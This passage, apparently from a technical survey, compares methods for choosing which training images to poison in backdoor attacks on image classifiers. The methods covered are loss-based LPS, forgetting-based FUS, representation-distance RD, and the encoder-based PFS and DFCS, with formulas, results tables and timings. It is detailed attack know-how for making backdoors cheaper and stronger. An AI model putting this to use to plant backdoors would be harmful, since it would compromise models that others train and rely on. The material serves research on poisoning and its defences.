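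The subtraction also depends on how the attacker builds the dataset. Xia and colleagues add poisoned copies and keep the originals, so the clean losses would be the same for every mask. The ranking would then depend only on the loss with the trigger, and frog B would come first.

Preferring typical pictures may make the poisoned samples easier to detect, since He and colleagues found that samples near the centre of their own class tend to be further from the target class after poisoning.

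### What the score leaves out

For fixed weights, the loss is a sum with one term per sample, so the score leaves out interactions between pairs of samples. Retraining the surrogate between rounds may correct some of this. For example, once the surrogate has learned one of two near-identical frog images with the trigger, its loss on the other should also fall. But if both images score highly in the last round, both enter the final mask.

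LPS seems to choose pictures that resemble each other. On Tiny-ImageNet, Zhu and colleagues measured the structural similarity of the chosen pictures within each class and found it higher for LPS than for FUS, though they compared only classes from which both methods had chosen pictures. They present this similarity as a characteristic of the method, not a fault. However, Li and colleagues blamed a lack of diversity for the poor results of their lowest-curvature pictures.

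A high score also doesn't show that poisoning a sample would help the backdoor on other pictures. Yang and colleagues analyse that effect with a similar subtraction, using gradients in place of losses:

d_i = ∇ℓ(f_θ(x̃_i), y_t) − ∇ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights, so d_i describes how replacing sample i changes the direction of training. The estimated benefit of poisoning sample i is −q · d_i, where q is the direction in weight space that makes the model more likely to assign a triggered test picture to the target class. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights against the gradient. Two samples could have the same LPS score but push the weights in different directions, one of which helps the trigger work on other pictures while the other only helps the model memorise a single odd example.

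### Constraints on the mask

Zhu and colleagues write the constraints as one equation,

Hm = α̃μ.

The matrix H has a row for each class and a column for each sample, with a 1 where the sample belongs to the class, so Hm counts the poisoned samples in each class. The vector μ lists the size of each class, with 0 for the target class, and α̃ is the share to poison in each remaining class. In the CIFAR-10 example with "airplane" as the target, α̃ is 108/45,000, or 0.24%, and the equation requires 0 airplanes and 12 pictures from each of the other nine classes.

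The equation fixes the total number of poisoned samples, excludes the target class and divides the samples equally among the other classes. If the target class is airplane, an airplane image with the trigger would keep its correct label, so the model could fit it without using the trigger. Zhu and colleagues require equal shares to make the selection more diverse, which partly makes up for the missing pair terms.

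They tested the constraints by removing them in turn on CIFAR-10. The figures are ASR:

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Full LPS | Target class allowed | Target class allowed, no equal shares | FUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.216% | 80.6% | 75.3% | 71.5% | 68.0% |
| Blended | 0.432% | 87.2% | 85.7% | 82.7% | 79.1% |
| SSBA | 0.432% | 23.3% | 21.2% | 20.4% | 14.9% |
| Trojan-WM | 0.216% | 93.3% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 77.6% |

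SSBA gives each picture its own faint trigger, while Trojan-WM is a watermark optimised to activate particular neurons. Each removal lowered the attack success rate by about one to five percentage points with all four triggers.

Much of LPS's lead over FUS comes from the constraints. With BadNets, removing both constraints cut the lead from 12.6 points to 3.5, or by about 70%. With SSBA and Trojan-WM, it cut the lead by about 35%. The original FUS has neither constraint, but an attacker could add both. Comparing LPS with that version of FUS would show how much the mask and the min-max training contribute by themselves.

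The experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effects of the two constraints. If the equal-shares rule stays but the target class is allowed, about a tenth of the budget goes to airplanes, and having fewer useful samples may explain the whole first drop. Zhu and colleagues did not include a version that excludes the target class but removes the equal-shares rule.

Tests of another selector also support equal shares. In *Influence-Based Fair Selection for Sample-Discriminative Backdoor Attacks*, Wei, He and colleagues (2025) estimate how much poisoning each sample would reduce the loss on triggered validation pictures, then choose the same number from every class. With a faint Blended trigger, equal shares raised ASR from 64.5% to 67.3% on ImageNet-10 and from 79.9% to 81.9% on a dataset of facial expressions. When they first narrowed the pool to typical pictures of each class, equal shares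 still added about two percentage points on both datasets.

Wei and colleagues explain the gain by looking at each original class separately. When the trigger is faint, FUS selects very different numbers of samples from different classes, and the backdoor then works well on some classes and badly on others. This is compatible with Xia and colleagues' finding that random selection does not improve when it copies the class mixture of FUS. A random sample from all classes is already fairly even, while a ranking without quotas can draw mostly from a few classes.

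### Attack success without defences

Zhu and colleagues trained each victim network for 100 epochs and report the mean and standard deviation of three trials. These are the ASR results on CIFAR-10 when all poisoned samples receive the same target label, in percent:

| Trigger | Selector | 0.054% | 0.108% | 0.216% | 0.432% | 0.864% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Random | 0.9 ± 0.1 | 1.7 ± 0.5 | 62.6 ± 5.2 | 81.7 ± 1.5 | 89.2 ± 1.1 |
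| BadNets | FUS | 0.8 ± 0.1 | 1.4 ± 0.2 | 64.7 ± 5.9 | 83.4 ± 2.1 | 90.1 ± 0.3 |
| BadNets | LPS | 0.8 ± 0.0 | 5.7 ± 1.8 | 76.4 ± 5.0 | 85.8 ± 5.4 | 91.6 ± 1.3 |
| Blended | Random | 8.9 ± 2.8 | 23.7 ± 3.1 | 50.7 ± 4.1 | 75.7 ± 1.5 | 89.5 ± 0.9 |
| Blended | FUS | 10.5 ± 2.0 | 22.3 ± 0.8 | 51.1 ± 2.8 | 80.5 ± 1.2 | 92.1 ± 0.8 |
| Blended | LPS | 9.1 ± 3.5 | 29.8 ± 3.9 | 64.6 ± 4.5 | 87.2 ± 0.8 | 97.5 ± 0.2 |

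LPS's largest gain over random choice was about 14 points with either trigger, at a poisoning rate of 0.216%. The gains were smaller at the lowest rates, where the attack fails whichever samples the attacker chooses, and at the highest, where random choice already works well. With BadNets at 0.432%, LPS's lead of 2.4 points over FUS was less than half its standard deviation, so it may be noise. With Blended, LPS kept a clear lead from 0.216% upwards.

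With the Blended attack, LPS reached an ASR of 87.2% using 216 poisoned pictures, a poisoning rate of 0.432%. Interpolating between the results for random selection suggests that it would need roughly 396 pictures to reach the same ASR, so LPS needed about 45% fewer.

Of the other two dirty-label triggers, LPS helped much more with Trojan-WM than with SSBA. With Trojan-WM at a 0.216% poisoning rate, ASR was 80.0 ± 7.2% for random choice, 78.9 ± 4.7% for FUS and 94.3 ± 0.8% for LPS. With SSBA at the same rate, all three selectors stayed near 2%. Even at 0.864%, LPS raised SSBA's ASR only from 60.4% to 64.4%.

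LPS had its largest gain in an all-to-all attack, in which the trigger makes the model predict the next class in the list instead of the correct one. With BadNets at a poisoning rate of 0.216%, ASR was 0.9% for random choice, 1.0% for FUS and 36.6% for LPS. Doubling the poisoning rate raised random choice to 39.9%, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points. ASR changes quickly with the poisoning rate in this range, so choosing modestly better samples can determine whether the model learns the backdoor.

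CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of 500 training pictures, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of the same size. With three poisoned pictures per non-target class, or a poisoning rate of just under 0.6%, the ASR results in percent were:

| Dataset | Trigger | Random | FUS | LPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | BadNets | 50.7 ± 2.7 | 51.1 ± 6.7 | 58.5 ± 1.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Blended | 68.5 ± 1.3 | 69.0 ± 5.4 | 81.7 ± 1.7 |
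| CIFAR-100 | SSBA | 18.7 ± 3.3 | 18.4 ± 1.5 | 21.5 ± 1.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Trojan-WM | 82.1 ± 0.5 | 84.8 ± 0.8 | 96.4 ± 1.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BadNets | 43.0 ± 1.9 | 43.7 ± 3.7 | 47.2 ± 3.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Blended | 84.9 ± 1.5 | 88.4 ± 0.9 | 96.2 ± 0.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SSBA | 76.1 ± 0.9 | 76.8 ± 1.6 | 82.6 ± 0.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Trojan-WM | 61.1 ± 3.9 | 51.1 ± 6.9 | 77.6 ± 2.9 |

LPS's gain over random choice appears on both datasets with Blended and Trojan-WM. With BadNets on Tiny-ImageNet, the gain was less than one percentage point at the other four poisoning rates that Zhu and colleagues tested.

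FUS does poorly in many of these tests, even compared with random selection. Xia and colleagues reported larger gains for it, but they kept the clean originals and usually poisoned more samples.

### Where LPS is weak

On CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.054%, or 27 pictures, LPS gave no clear gain except with the clean-label SIG trigger. Yang and colleagues poisoned 20 CIFAR-10 pictures with a BadNets trigger and reached an ASR of 81.2% with random choice and 98.3% with their best selector. This contradicts Zhu and colleagues' general conclusion that so few samples with a fixed trigger cannot implant a backdoor, whichever ones the attacker selects. Yang and colleagues used a different victim network and training setup, and did not test LPS. The result at 0.054% therefore shows that the attack was too weak in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, but not how LPS would perform with 20 or 30 pictures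 where the attack can succeed.

LPS also depends on the trigger, because every score includes the loss of the triggered picture. An attacker who changes the trigger has to run the search again to get new scores. Samples chosen for one trigger may still work with another, as Li and colleagues found for some pairs of triggers, but their experiment used FUS.

The scores also depend on the surrogate. In the main experiments, the surrogate and the victim were both ResNets with the same optimiser, batch size and initial learning rate, which makes this a favourable test of transfer. Wei and colleagues found that their selector worked best when the attacker's network and training settings matched the victim's. LPS also calculates its scores from a surrogate's loss, so it could lose some of its advantage when the two setups differ.

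There is no proof that the alternating updates settle on a stable mask. Sorting solves the attacker's half of the problem exactly, but one epoch of training only partly solves the surrogate's half, and the two steps can undo each other. Suppose only one picture can be poisoned, and frog A is selected with a score of 1.9. The surrogate then trains on frog A with the trigger instead of the clean version. Its triggered loss might fall from 2.0 to 0.8 while its clean loss rises from 0.1 to 0.4, which lowers its score to 0.4. If frog B now scores 1.0, it replaces frog A. The surrogate goes back to training on the clean frog A, whose score may rise again, and the two pictures could keep replacing each other.

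The timing of the last mask matters because the search stops after 15 rounds. Zhu and colleagues cut the learning rate after 35 and 55 epochs. With one epoch per round, the surrogate stops training at epoch 15, before the first cut, while its weights are still changing quickly. They tried between 1 and 50 rounds and chose 15 because the attack success rate was high and stable between 10 and 20. An attacker without access to the victim's results would have to tune this number on a surrogate.

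The reported figures for LPS vary between experiments. With BadNets on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.216%, its ASR was 76.4% in the main results, 80.6% in the test of constraints and 81.9% in the undefended baseline for the tests of defences. With Blended at the same rate, LPS led random choice by 14.0 points in the main results but by only 6.5 points in that baseline (59.7% against 53.2%). LPS beat random choice each time, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

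Independent tests would help settle it, but later comparisons have left LPS out. In 2025, Wei and colleagues tested their selector against random choice, FUS, representation distance and a method based on high-frequency image content. Yang and colleagues compared seven selectors under one protocol in 2026, also without LPS. Zhu and colleagues had released LPS as a preprint in July 2023, and Wei and colleagues still cited it as a preprint.

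## How does selection by representation distance work?

In selection by representation distance, as in LPS, the attacker looks for poisoned samples that a surrogate model is slow to assign to the target class. The attacker scores each sample using the surrogate's predicted probabilities after only about six epochs of training. The representation-distance (RD) score, like the forgetting count, comes from research on training without an attacker.

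### Finding important pictures early

Counting forgetting events takes a large part of a training run. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) looked for a measure that could identify important pictures within the first few epochs.

They began with the effect of one picture on a single training step. Each step moves the network's weights against the gradient of the loss, which is the sum of the gradients for the individual pictures. Write g_i for the gradient of picture i. Removing picture i from the step changes the rate at which the loss falls on some other picture by at most

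c × ‖g_i‖,

where ‖g_i‖ is the length of the gradient and c doesn't depend on i. A picture with a short gradient therefore has little influence on what the network learns about other pictures. A long gradient guarantees nothing, because several long gradients can point in different directions and cancel out.

Paul and colleagues based two scores on this result. GraNd is the average length of a picture's gradient over several training runs. EL2N is the average length of its prediction error, which is the difference between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct label. Using EL2N scores from a few epochs into training, they could discard the lowest-scoring half of CIFAR-10, or the lowest-scoring quarter of CIFAR-100, and train new networks to the same accuracy.

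An earlier version of Paul and colleagues' paper reported that GraNd worked on an untrained network. Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, confirmed the paper's findings overall but found that this result came from a software bug, and Paul and colleagues corrected it.

Other findings by Paul and colleagues matter to an attacker who borrows their method. They averaged every score over ten training runs, which worked better than using scores from a single network. They also found that when they trained on 40% of CIFAR-10, the best subset left out about 500 of the highest-scoring pictures. Many pictures at the top of the ranking were unrepresentative of their class, showed an object from an odd angle or had the wrong label.

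### Deriving the RD score

In *Computation and Data Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, Wu, Han and colleagues applied the same reasoning to poisoned samples. They look for the set S with the largest total gradient length:

maximise Σ ‖∇ℓ(f_θ(x̃_i), y_t)‖, summed over the samples in S.

Here x̃_i is a picture with the trigger, y_t is the target class and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights θ. A sample with a longer gradient moves the weights further during training, so Wu and colleagues expect it to contribute more to the backdoor. This is a hypothesis, because the sum ignores the directions of the gradients.

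The chain rule splits each gradient into two factors. Write z_k for the network's raw output for class k and p_k for the probability that it gives that class. Let t_k be 1 for the target class and 0 for every other class. With cross-entropy loss,

∇ℓ = Σ (p_k − t_k) ∇z_k, summed over the K classes.

The factor p_k − t_k is the prediction error for class k. The factor ∇z_k, the network gradient, describes how the raw output for class k responds to small changes in the weights. The attacker can get all the prediction errors by running the picture through the network once, while the network gradients take further computation and have as many entries as the network has weights. Wu and colleagues keep the prediction errors and drop the network gradients, which gives

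RD(x̃) = ‖p − t‖ = √[(p_1 − t_1)² + … + (p_K − t_K)²].

The one-hot vector t has a 1 for the target class and a 0 for every other class. The RD score is the straight-line distance from the predicted probabilities to t. It has the same form as EL2N, but it uses a poisoned picture and its false label instead of a clean picture and its true label, and it is not averaged over training runs.

### What the approximation loses

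Paul and colleagues state when the network gradients can safely drop out. The gradients for different classes must be roughly at right angles to each other, and they must have similar lengths across classes and pictures. If they all have the same length G, the full gradient has length

G × ‖p − t‖,

and since G is the same for every picture, the RD score puts the pictures in the same order as the full gradient.

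If the network gradients differ in length between pictures, ranking by RD score can give a different order from ranking by full gradient length. Suppose frog A has an RD score of 1.2 and network gradients of length 1, while frog B has an RD score of 0.9 and network gradients of length 2. Multiplying score by length gives full gradients of length 1.2 and 1.8, so frog B would move the weights further, but frog A ranks first by RD score.

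In Paul and colleagues' experiments, which used clean pictures, the approximation became accurate after a few epochs. It may not hold for poisoned pictures, which share a trigger and a false label. Wu and colleagues support the score by measuring ASR, not by comparing it with full gradients. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same simplification in its own selector and describes it as a motivation for the score, not an exact result.

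### What the score measures

The RD score compares the network's output probabilities with the target label. Despite its name, it doesn't measure distance between the network's internal representations, whereas Yang and colleagues' selector, for example, compares hidden-layer features.

The score also differs from the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the target class. Consider three triggered pictures in a ten-class problem with "airplane" as the target:

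| Picture | Probability of "airplane" | Remaining probability | Cross-entropy | RD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 on "frog" | 2.30 | 1.27 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 on each of the nine other classes | 2.30 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.7 on "frog" | 1.20 | 0.99 |

The RD score is √(0.9² + 0.9²) = 1.27 for picture A and √(0.9² + 9 × 0.1²) = 0.95 for picture B. The two pictures have the same loss, but the score is higher when the network confidently chooses one wrong class. Picture C also scores higher than picture B, although C's loss is only about half as large.

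Wu and colleagues say the RD score orders samples almost the same way as other classification losses. With two classes the order is identical, because the score is √2 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the target class. With ten classes the orders can differ, as pictures B and C show.

An attacker who ranks by RD score therefore tends to keep pictures that the network confidently assigns to another class despite the trigger. LPS also tends to select pictures that are easy to classify without the trigger. Unlike LPS, the RD score ignores the original label, so a picture of a cat mislabelled "frog" could still score highly.

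Lee and colleagues object that a high RD score may reflect the picture more than the trigger. Suppose two triggered pictures both have a 0.1 probability of "airplane" and a 0.9 probability of "frog", so their RD scores are equal. Without the trigger, the probability of "airplane" falls to 0.001 for the first picture and stays at 0.1 for the second, so the trigger raised it a hundredfold for the first and had no effect on the second. Lee and colleagues would poison the first, because they look for samples whose prediction changes most when they neutralise the trigger.

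They are right that the score cannot make this distinction, but that doesn't settle which sample is more useful. Wu and colleagues argue that the best samples are those the network has not yet learned to assign to the target class, because these can still change the network the most. On that view, a picture on which the trigger has had little effect so far could be valuable. The evidence against RD comes from models of computer code, where selecting by RD sometimes failed to plant a measurable backdoor.

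### The search

Wu and colleagues keep FUS's loop of filtering and refilling but replace the forgetting count with the RD score. In each of ten rounds, the attacker trains the surrogate for only six epochs before scoring. The filter ratio α starts at 0.3 and shrinks during the search. The surrogate presumably starts from scratch in each round, because if it kept its weights, it would have trained for 18 epochs by the end of the third round, long enough to spoil the scores.

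The loop relies on the observation that samples mostly keep their ranking by score when the other samples in the poisoned set change. Otherwise, a high score in one round would be a poor reason to keep a sample for the next.

The whole search takes 60 epochs. Wu and colleagues give a budget of 300 epochs for forgetting scores on the same image datasets. That is 30 epochs per round, half of what Xia and colleagues used. Li and colleagues, from the group that developed FUS, acknowledge that its repeated training makes it impractical for large or complex models. When Yang and colleagues timed both selectors on CIFAR-10, RD took 354 seconds and FUS took 3,542. On Tiny-ImageNet, RD took 795 seconds and FUS took 18,901.

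A 60-epoch search takes about as much training as two complete victim models, because Wu and colleagues train their image classifiers for 30 epochs. That is more computation than they suggest when they describe the search as needing only several extra epochs. LPS needs 15 epochs.

Stopping the forgetting count after six epochs would not give an attacker the same saving. A sample can be forgotten at most three times in six checks, so many samples would tie, whereas RD scores vary continuously. Wu and colleagues found forgetting scores almost useless this early. Paul and colleagues got useful early forgetting scores for clean images, but they averaged them over ten runs.

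### Attack success on images

For CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues used a yellow 5 × 5 patch in the bottom right corner as the trigger and "airplane" as the target class. They trained ResNet-18 at poisoning rates from 0.06% to 0.14%, or 30 to 70 images. Selecting by representation distance (RD) gave a higher attack success rate (ASR) than selecting by forgetting scores at the lowest poisoning rates, and about the same ASR at the higher ones. Wu and colleagues attribute the advantage at low rates to forgetting counts being too coarse. Both methods also gave more consistent results than random selection.

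They found the same pattern on ImageNet-10, which has 13,000 larger photographs, using a blue patch as the trigger. They tested poisoning rates from 0.4% to 0.9%, or 52 to 117 photographs.

The exact figures for CIFAR-10 come from an experiment on differences between the attacker's and the victim's training settings. The victim always trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.05. This table gives the ASR for random choice, for a surrogate with the same settings and for one that used the Adam optimiser, a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 0.01:

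| Poisoning rate | Random choice | RD, same settings | RD, all three settings different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 85.7 ± 2.8% | 94.0 ± 1.8% | 91.1 ± 6.1% |
| 0.08% | 87.2 ± 5.3% | 93.5 ± 2.7% | 92.7 ± 5.6% |
| 0.09% | 90.9 ± 3.0% | 98.0 ± 1.9% | 95.3 ± 2.9% |
| 0.10% | 91.4 ± 3.7% | 96.1 ± 2.0% | 96.1 ± 2.7% |
| 0.11% | 92.7 ± 5.5% | 98.9 ± 0.5% | 96.4 ± 2.1% |

The poisoning rates in this table are corrected. Wu and colleagues print rates of 0.7% to 1.1% beside these results, but their charts show 0.07% to 0.11%. They probably misplaced a decimal point, because the charts show similar ASRs at the lower rates. If the printed rates were right, the attacker would have poisoned 350 to 550 pictures instead of 35 to 55, which would make the result much less impressive.

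When the settings matched, selection by representation distance (RD) raised the attack success rate (ASR) by about five to eight percentage points over random choice. When all three settings differed, the gain was about four to six points. Wu and colleagues tested five other mismatched combinations, and in all of them RD had a higher mean ASR than random choice at every poisoning rate.

The experiment is less informative about which mismatches matter. One surrogate with a different optimiser had a slightly higher average ASR than the surrogate that matched the victim, which suggests the smaller differences are mostly noise. Two combinations also have identical means and spreads at the two lowest rates, probably because of a copying error.

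To test transfer between architectures, Wu and colleagues selected samples with MobileNet or VGG-16 and trained ResNet-18 as the victim. RD transferred better than forgetting scores (FUS), especially at low poisoning rates. Their charts for this test leave out random choice, so they can't show how much of the gain over random choice survived the change of architecture. All three networks are convolutional image classifiers, and the attacker searched the same clean data the victim trained on.

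Paul and colleagues' results on clean images make some transfer plausible. They found that a ranking from one architecture or set of training settings also worked for pruning the data of another, and took this as evidence that importance is largely a property of the dataset. However, their rankings were averages over ten runs, and they suggest that averaging removes the influence of one network's particular weights. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, score each poisoned set with a single surrogate.

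Yang and colleagues tested RD independently while studying a competing selector. They ran five trials for each of six combinations of dataset and trigger, using 20 poisoned images for CIFAR-10 and between 23 and 150 for two other datasets. RD beat random choice in all six combinations and beat FUS in five. Across the six, ASR averaged 83.4% for random choice, 87.6% for FUS and 91.1% for RD. This is stronger evidence for RD than the original comparison, because the researchers had no stake in RD's success and used three datasets and both standard triggers.

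The target class also affects ASR. Wu and colleagues attacked only one target class per dataset. When Yang and colleagues made "frog" the target in CIFAR-10, RD's ASR fell to about 70%, compared with 91% for "airplane". Random selection's ASR fell further, to about 45%, so RD's advantage over it grew.

### Why longer training makes the selection worse

RD selection works best early in the surrogate's training and gets worse as training continues, even though more training would normally make the surrogate more accurate. Wu and colleagues varied the number of epochs before scoring, with ResNet-18 and 50 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Beyond about 15 epochs, the selected samples gave a lower ASR than random ones.

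Wu and colleagues explain that the surrogate has by then almost fitted the most influential poisoned samples. Their prediction errors have shrunk, so their RD scores are low and the filter discards them. Suppose that two triggered pictures compete for a place and that the surrogate puts all the remaining probability on "frog":

| Picture | Probability of "airplane" at epoch 6 | RD score | Probability of "airplane" at epoch 20 | RD score |
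|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog A | 0.05 | 1.34 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Frog B | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

At epoch 6, the attacker keeps frog A. By epoch 20, the surrogate has learned to label frog A an airplane, and the attacker replaces it with frog B. If frog A scored high early on because learning it requires a strong response to the trigger, the late ranking removes the kind of sample the attacker wanted.

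This also helps explain why late selection can be worse than random choice. If every score fell towards zero, training noise would determine the order and the selection would be close to random. A ranking does worse than random only if it is systematically wrong. The samples that still score highly late in training may be pictures that no network fits easily, like the odd and mislabelled ones at the top of Paul and colleagues' ranking. This last point is conjecture, because Wu and colleagues did not examine which pictures the late search selected.

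Scoring too early should also fail, because an untrained network that gave every class a probability of 0.1 would give every triggered picture the same RD score, 0.95. The surrogate has to learn enough about ordinary frogs and airplanes to give the candidates different scores, but not so much about the poisoned samples that it fits them all.

How long that window lasts probably depends on the attack. It should close sooner if the poisoned set is larger, because the surrogate trains on more examples of the trigger, or if the trigger is easier to learn. Paul and colleagues successfully pruned clean data with EL2N scores from epoch 20, so epoch 15 is not special. An attacker who changes the dataset, trigger or poisoning rate would have to use a surrogate to find a suitable stopping point again.

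LPS also trains its surrogate for 15 epochs, but it re-ranks the whole pool after each epoch, so it can replace a poisoned sample that the surrogate has fitted. In RD's search, the surrogate trains on the same poisoned samples for the whole round, and the attacker then scores only those samples.

### How little of the data the search covers

RD inherits FUS's local search. With 50 poisoned pictures, ten rounds and α fixed at 0.3, the attacker scores at most

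50 + 9 × 15 = 185 pictures,

or less than 0.4% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Because α shrinks, the true number is lower. As in FUS, the pictures from the last refill never receive a score.

Wu and colleagues found that using fewer search rounds generally lowered ASR and made it less consistent. The effect of α on mean ASR was unclear, but results varied least when α was between about 0.2 and 0.4. They explain that this range balances examining more images against leaving fewer random ones in the final set.

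Searching more candidates might not help. The RD score rates each sample separately, and Yang and colleagues argue that such rankings select too many similar pictures. Paul and colleagues saw a related problem when they kept only a very small, high-scoring part of a dataset. Accuracy fell sharply, which they attribute to poor coverage of the remaining kinds of picture. An attacker who took the top 50 of all 45,000 non-airplane pictures could end up with many near-duplicates or oddities. Drawing only 185 candidates at random limits how extreme the selection can become, which may reduce this risk.

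### No test against detection

Wu and colleagues say that poisoning fewer samples makes an attack harder to detect, but they did not test their attack against any defence. Their selector is among those that He and colleagues describe as designed to make attacks succeed, without regard to whether the attacks resist defences.

As with LPS, if the RD score favours pictures typical of their own class, each poisoned picture would be easier to find for a defence that looks for outliers in the network's internal representation. The score alone doesn't establish this, because it measures a surrogate's outputs after six epochs, while such a defence examines the hidden-layer features of a fully trained model. A picture far from the target at epoch 6 may lie much closer once the victim model has learned the trigger.

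## Can samples be chosen without a trial attack?

FUS, LPS and RD all involve a trial attack, in which the attacker trains a surrogate on poisoned data. An attacker can avoid this by using a pretrained encoder, a network that somebody else has trained on ordinary images. The encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers called features, which are usually similar for pictures with similar contents. Selectors built on an encoder compare these hidden-layer features, whereas the RD score uses only output probabilities.

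### The objection to trial attacks

The Proxy attack-Free Strategy (PFS) dates from 2023, and several of its designers had also worked on FUS. The PFS designers object to trial attacks partly because repeated training is slow and partly because the surrogate model may learn the trigger differently from the victim model.

A trigger is a shortcut, a simple cue that lets the network predict the label without using the rest of the picture. How quickly a network learns a shortcut depends on its design and training settings. For example, the surrogate might learn the white square within two epochs, while a victim trained with a lower learning rate needs ten. The attacker's ranking may then be wrong for the victim, because samples that were hard for the surrogate may be easy for the victim.

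Most published transfer tests show only a modest loss. Xia and colleagues still needed 9% to 59% fewer poisoned samples when the victim's settings differed, and in *Computation and Data Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, RD selection kept most of its gain when three settings differed. FUS++ did worse than random choice in one mismatched test, so the objection holds in some cases.

Experiments in which PFS beats FUS can't establish the objection, because PFS may use a better criterion. A direct test would keep the selector fixed, change the victim and measure whether the selector's lead over random choice shrinks. A fall in ASR alone would not be enough, because some victims are harder to backdoor whichever samples the attacker chooses. Yang and colleagues' selector uses no surrogate, yet its ASR ranged from 92.6% to 98.3% when victims trained with SGD and from 86.3% to 91.8% when they trained with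 Adam.

Yang and colleagues also compared PFS with selectors that use trial attacks. One of these, RD, had a higher mean ASR than PFS in five of six combinations of dataset and trigger. The surrogate and the victim were closely related 18-layer networks, which favours RD. The result suggests that a trial attack is worth running when the attacker can guess the victim's setup, but it doesn't show what happens when the guess is badly wrong.

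### How PFS works

PFS compares each picture with its own triggered version:

1. Run the clean picture x through the pretrained encoder φ to get its features, φ(x).
2. Add the trigger and run the result x̃ through the same encoder to get φ(x̃).
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two sets of features.
4. Discard the candidates with low similarity.
5. Draw the required number of samples at random from the rest, then poison them.

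Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

sim(x, x̃) = φ(x) · φ(x̃) / (‖φ(x)‖ × ‖φ(x̃)‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose an encoder gives only two features. The trigger changes frog A's features from (3, 4) to (3, 5), a similarity of 0.99, and frog B's from (4, 3) to (1, 3), a similarity of 0.82. PFS would keep frog A and might discard frog B.

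The designers had observed that high-similarity samples produce a stronger backdoor than low-similarity ones. A plausible reason is that the encoder still represents frog A much like an ordinary frog after the attacker adds the trigger. To label it "airplane", the victim must become sensitive to the small difference the trigger makes. If the trigger covers the head of frog B, the victim could learn to associate the damaged outline with "airplane", and that association would not carry over to other pictures.

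The score fails when the trigger blends into the picture. A white square in the corner of a picture with a white background changes nothing, so the picture's similarity is 1, the highest possible. Poisoning it would only add a mislabelled picture of a frog to the dataset, without teaching the victim model anything about the trigger.

### Why the top of a ranking can lose to random choice

PFS draws at random in the last step because the highest-ranked samples are often alike. The same trigger changes the features of two near-identical images of frogs in nearly the same way, so if one ranks near the top, the other probably does too.

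The loss from this repetition grows quickly with the number of samples because it depends on the number of pairs, and 20 pictures form 190 pairs. In an invented example, each of 20 similar frog pictures would add 5 points to ASR by itself, but each pair loses 0.5 points through overlap, so the set adds 20 × 5 − 190 × 0.5 = 5 points. Twenty varied pictures that add only 3 points each, with no overlap, would add 60. Randomly chosen samples are somewhat weaker individually but usually more varied, so they can raise ASR more than samples chosen by a ranking whose individual scores are perfectly accurate.

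Li and colleagues had the same problem with FUS++ and solved it by drawing at random from a larger pool of low-curvature images. PFS does the same with a different score. The attacker has to choose the pool's size, because a small pool selects near-duplicates again and a large one makes the selection almost random.

A random draw also leaves gaps. If the remaining candidates fall into 20 equally large groups of similar pictures and the attacker draws 20 pictures, each group has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of getting none. On average, about seven groups have no poisoned picture, while others have two or three. Yang and colleagues criticize PFS for this because it encourages diversity by chance and does not control how the budget is spread over the candidates.

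### Attack success and time saved

In Yang and colleagues' tests, PFS averaged an ASR of 88.2% over the six combinations, compared with 83.4% for random choice and 91.1% for RD. Its gain over random choice was 6.4 points with Blended on CIFAR-10, but was within the variation between runs with both triggers on Tiny-ImageNet. The attacker poisoned 100 or 150 pictures on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 20 on CIFAR-10, and a random choice of 100 or more may already be varied enough.

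PFS saves far more time than it gains in ASR. Yang and colleagues measured the whole selection process, including any surrogate training, in seconds:

| Selector | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUS | 3,542 | 18,901 | 2,800 |
| RD | 354 | 795 | 302 |
| PFS | 43 | 101 | 12 |
| High-frequency energy | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| DFCS | 21 | 47 | 5 |

Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, PFS was about 80 times faster than FUS and about eight times faster than RD. But an attacker selects samples only once, and RD took less than 15 minutes on each dataset, so the time saved is unlikely to decide whether an attack on data of this size is practical. It would matter more with larger datasets or larger surrogates. These times also don't include pretraining the encoder that PFS and DFCS use.

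High-frequency-energy selection, which Xun and colleagues introduced in 2024, is simpler still. A picture can be broken down into low frequencies, which describe broad areas such as a clear sky, and high frequencies, which describe fine detail such as fur or sharp edges. The attacker scores each candidate by the strength of its high-frequency part, without training a surrogate model. In Yang and colleagues' tests, this method averaged 87.8%, close to PFS. It still scores each picture separately, so the attacker could end up choosing twenty pictures of the same kind.

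### Choosing one sample from each group

Yang and colleagues' selector, Distributional Feature Coverage Sample Selection (DFCS), spreads the poisoned samples across the feature space. The attacker encodes every clean picture outside the target class and scales its features to length 1. The attacker then divides the resulting points into as many groups as there are samples to poison, and poisons the picture nearest the centre of each group. To poison 20 pictures in CIFAR-10, the attacker divides 45,000 pictures into 20 groups averaging 2,250 each.

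The grouping method is k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest centre and then moves each centre to the mean of its points. On CIFAR-10 the grouping took 0.16 seconds, so encoding the pictures must account for most of the 21 seconds in the table. PFS took about twice as long with the same encoder, probably because it encodes each picture both with and without the trigger.

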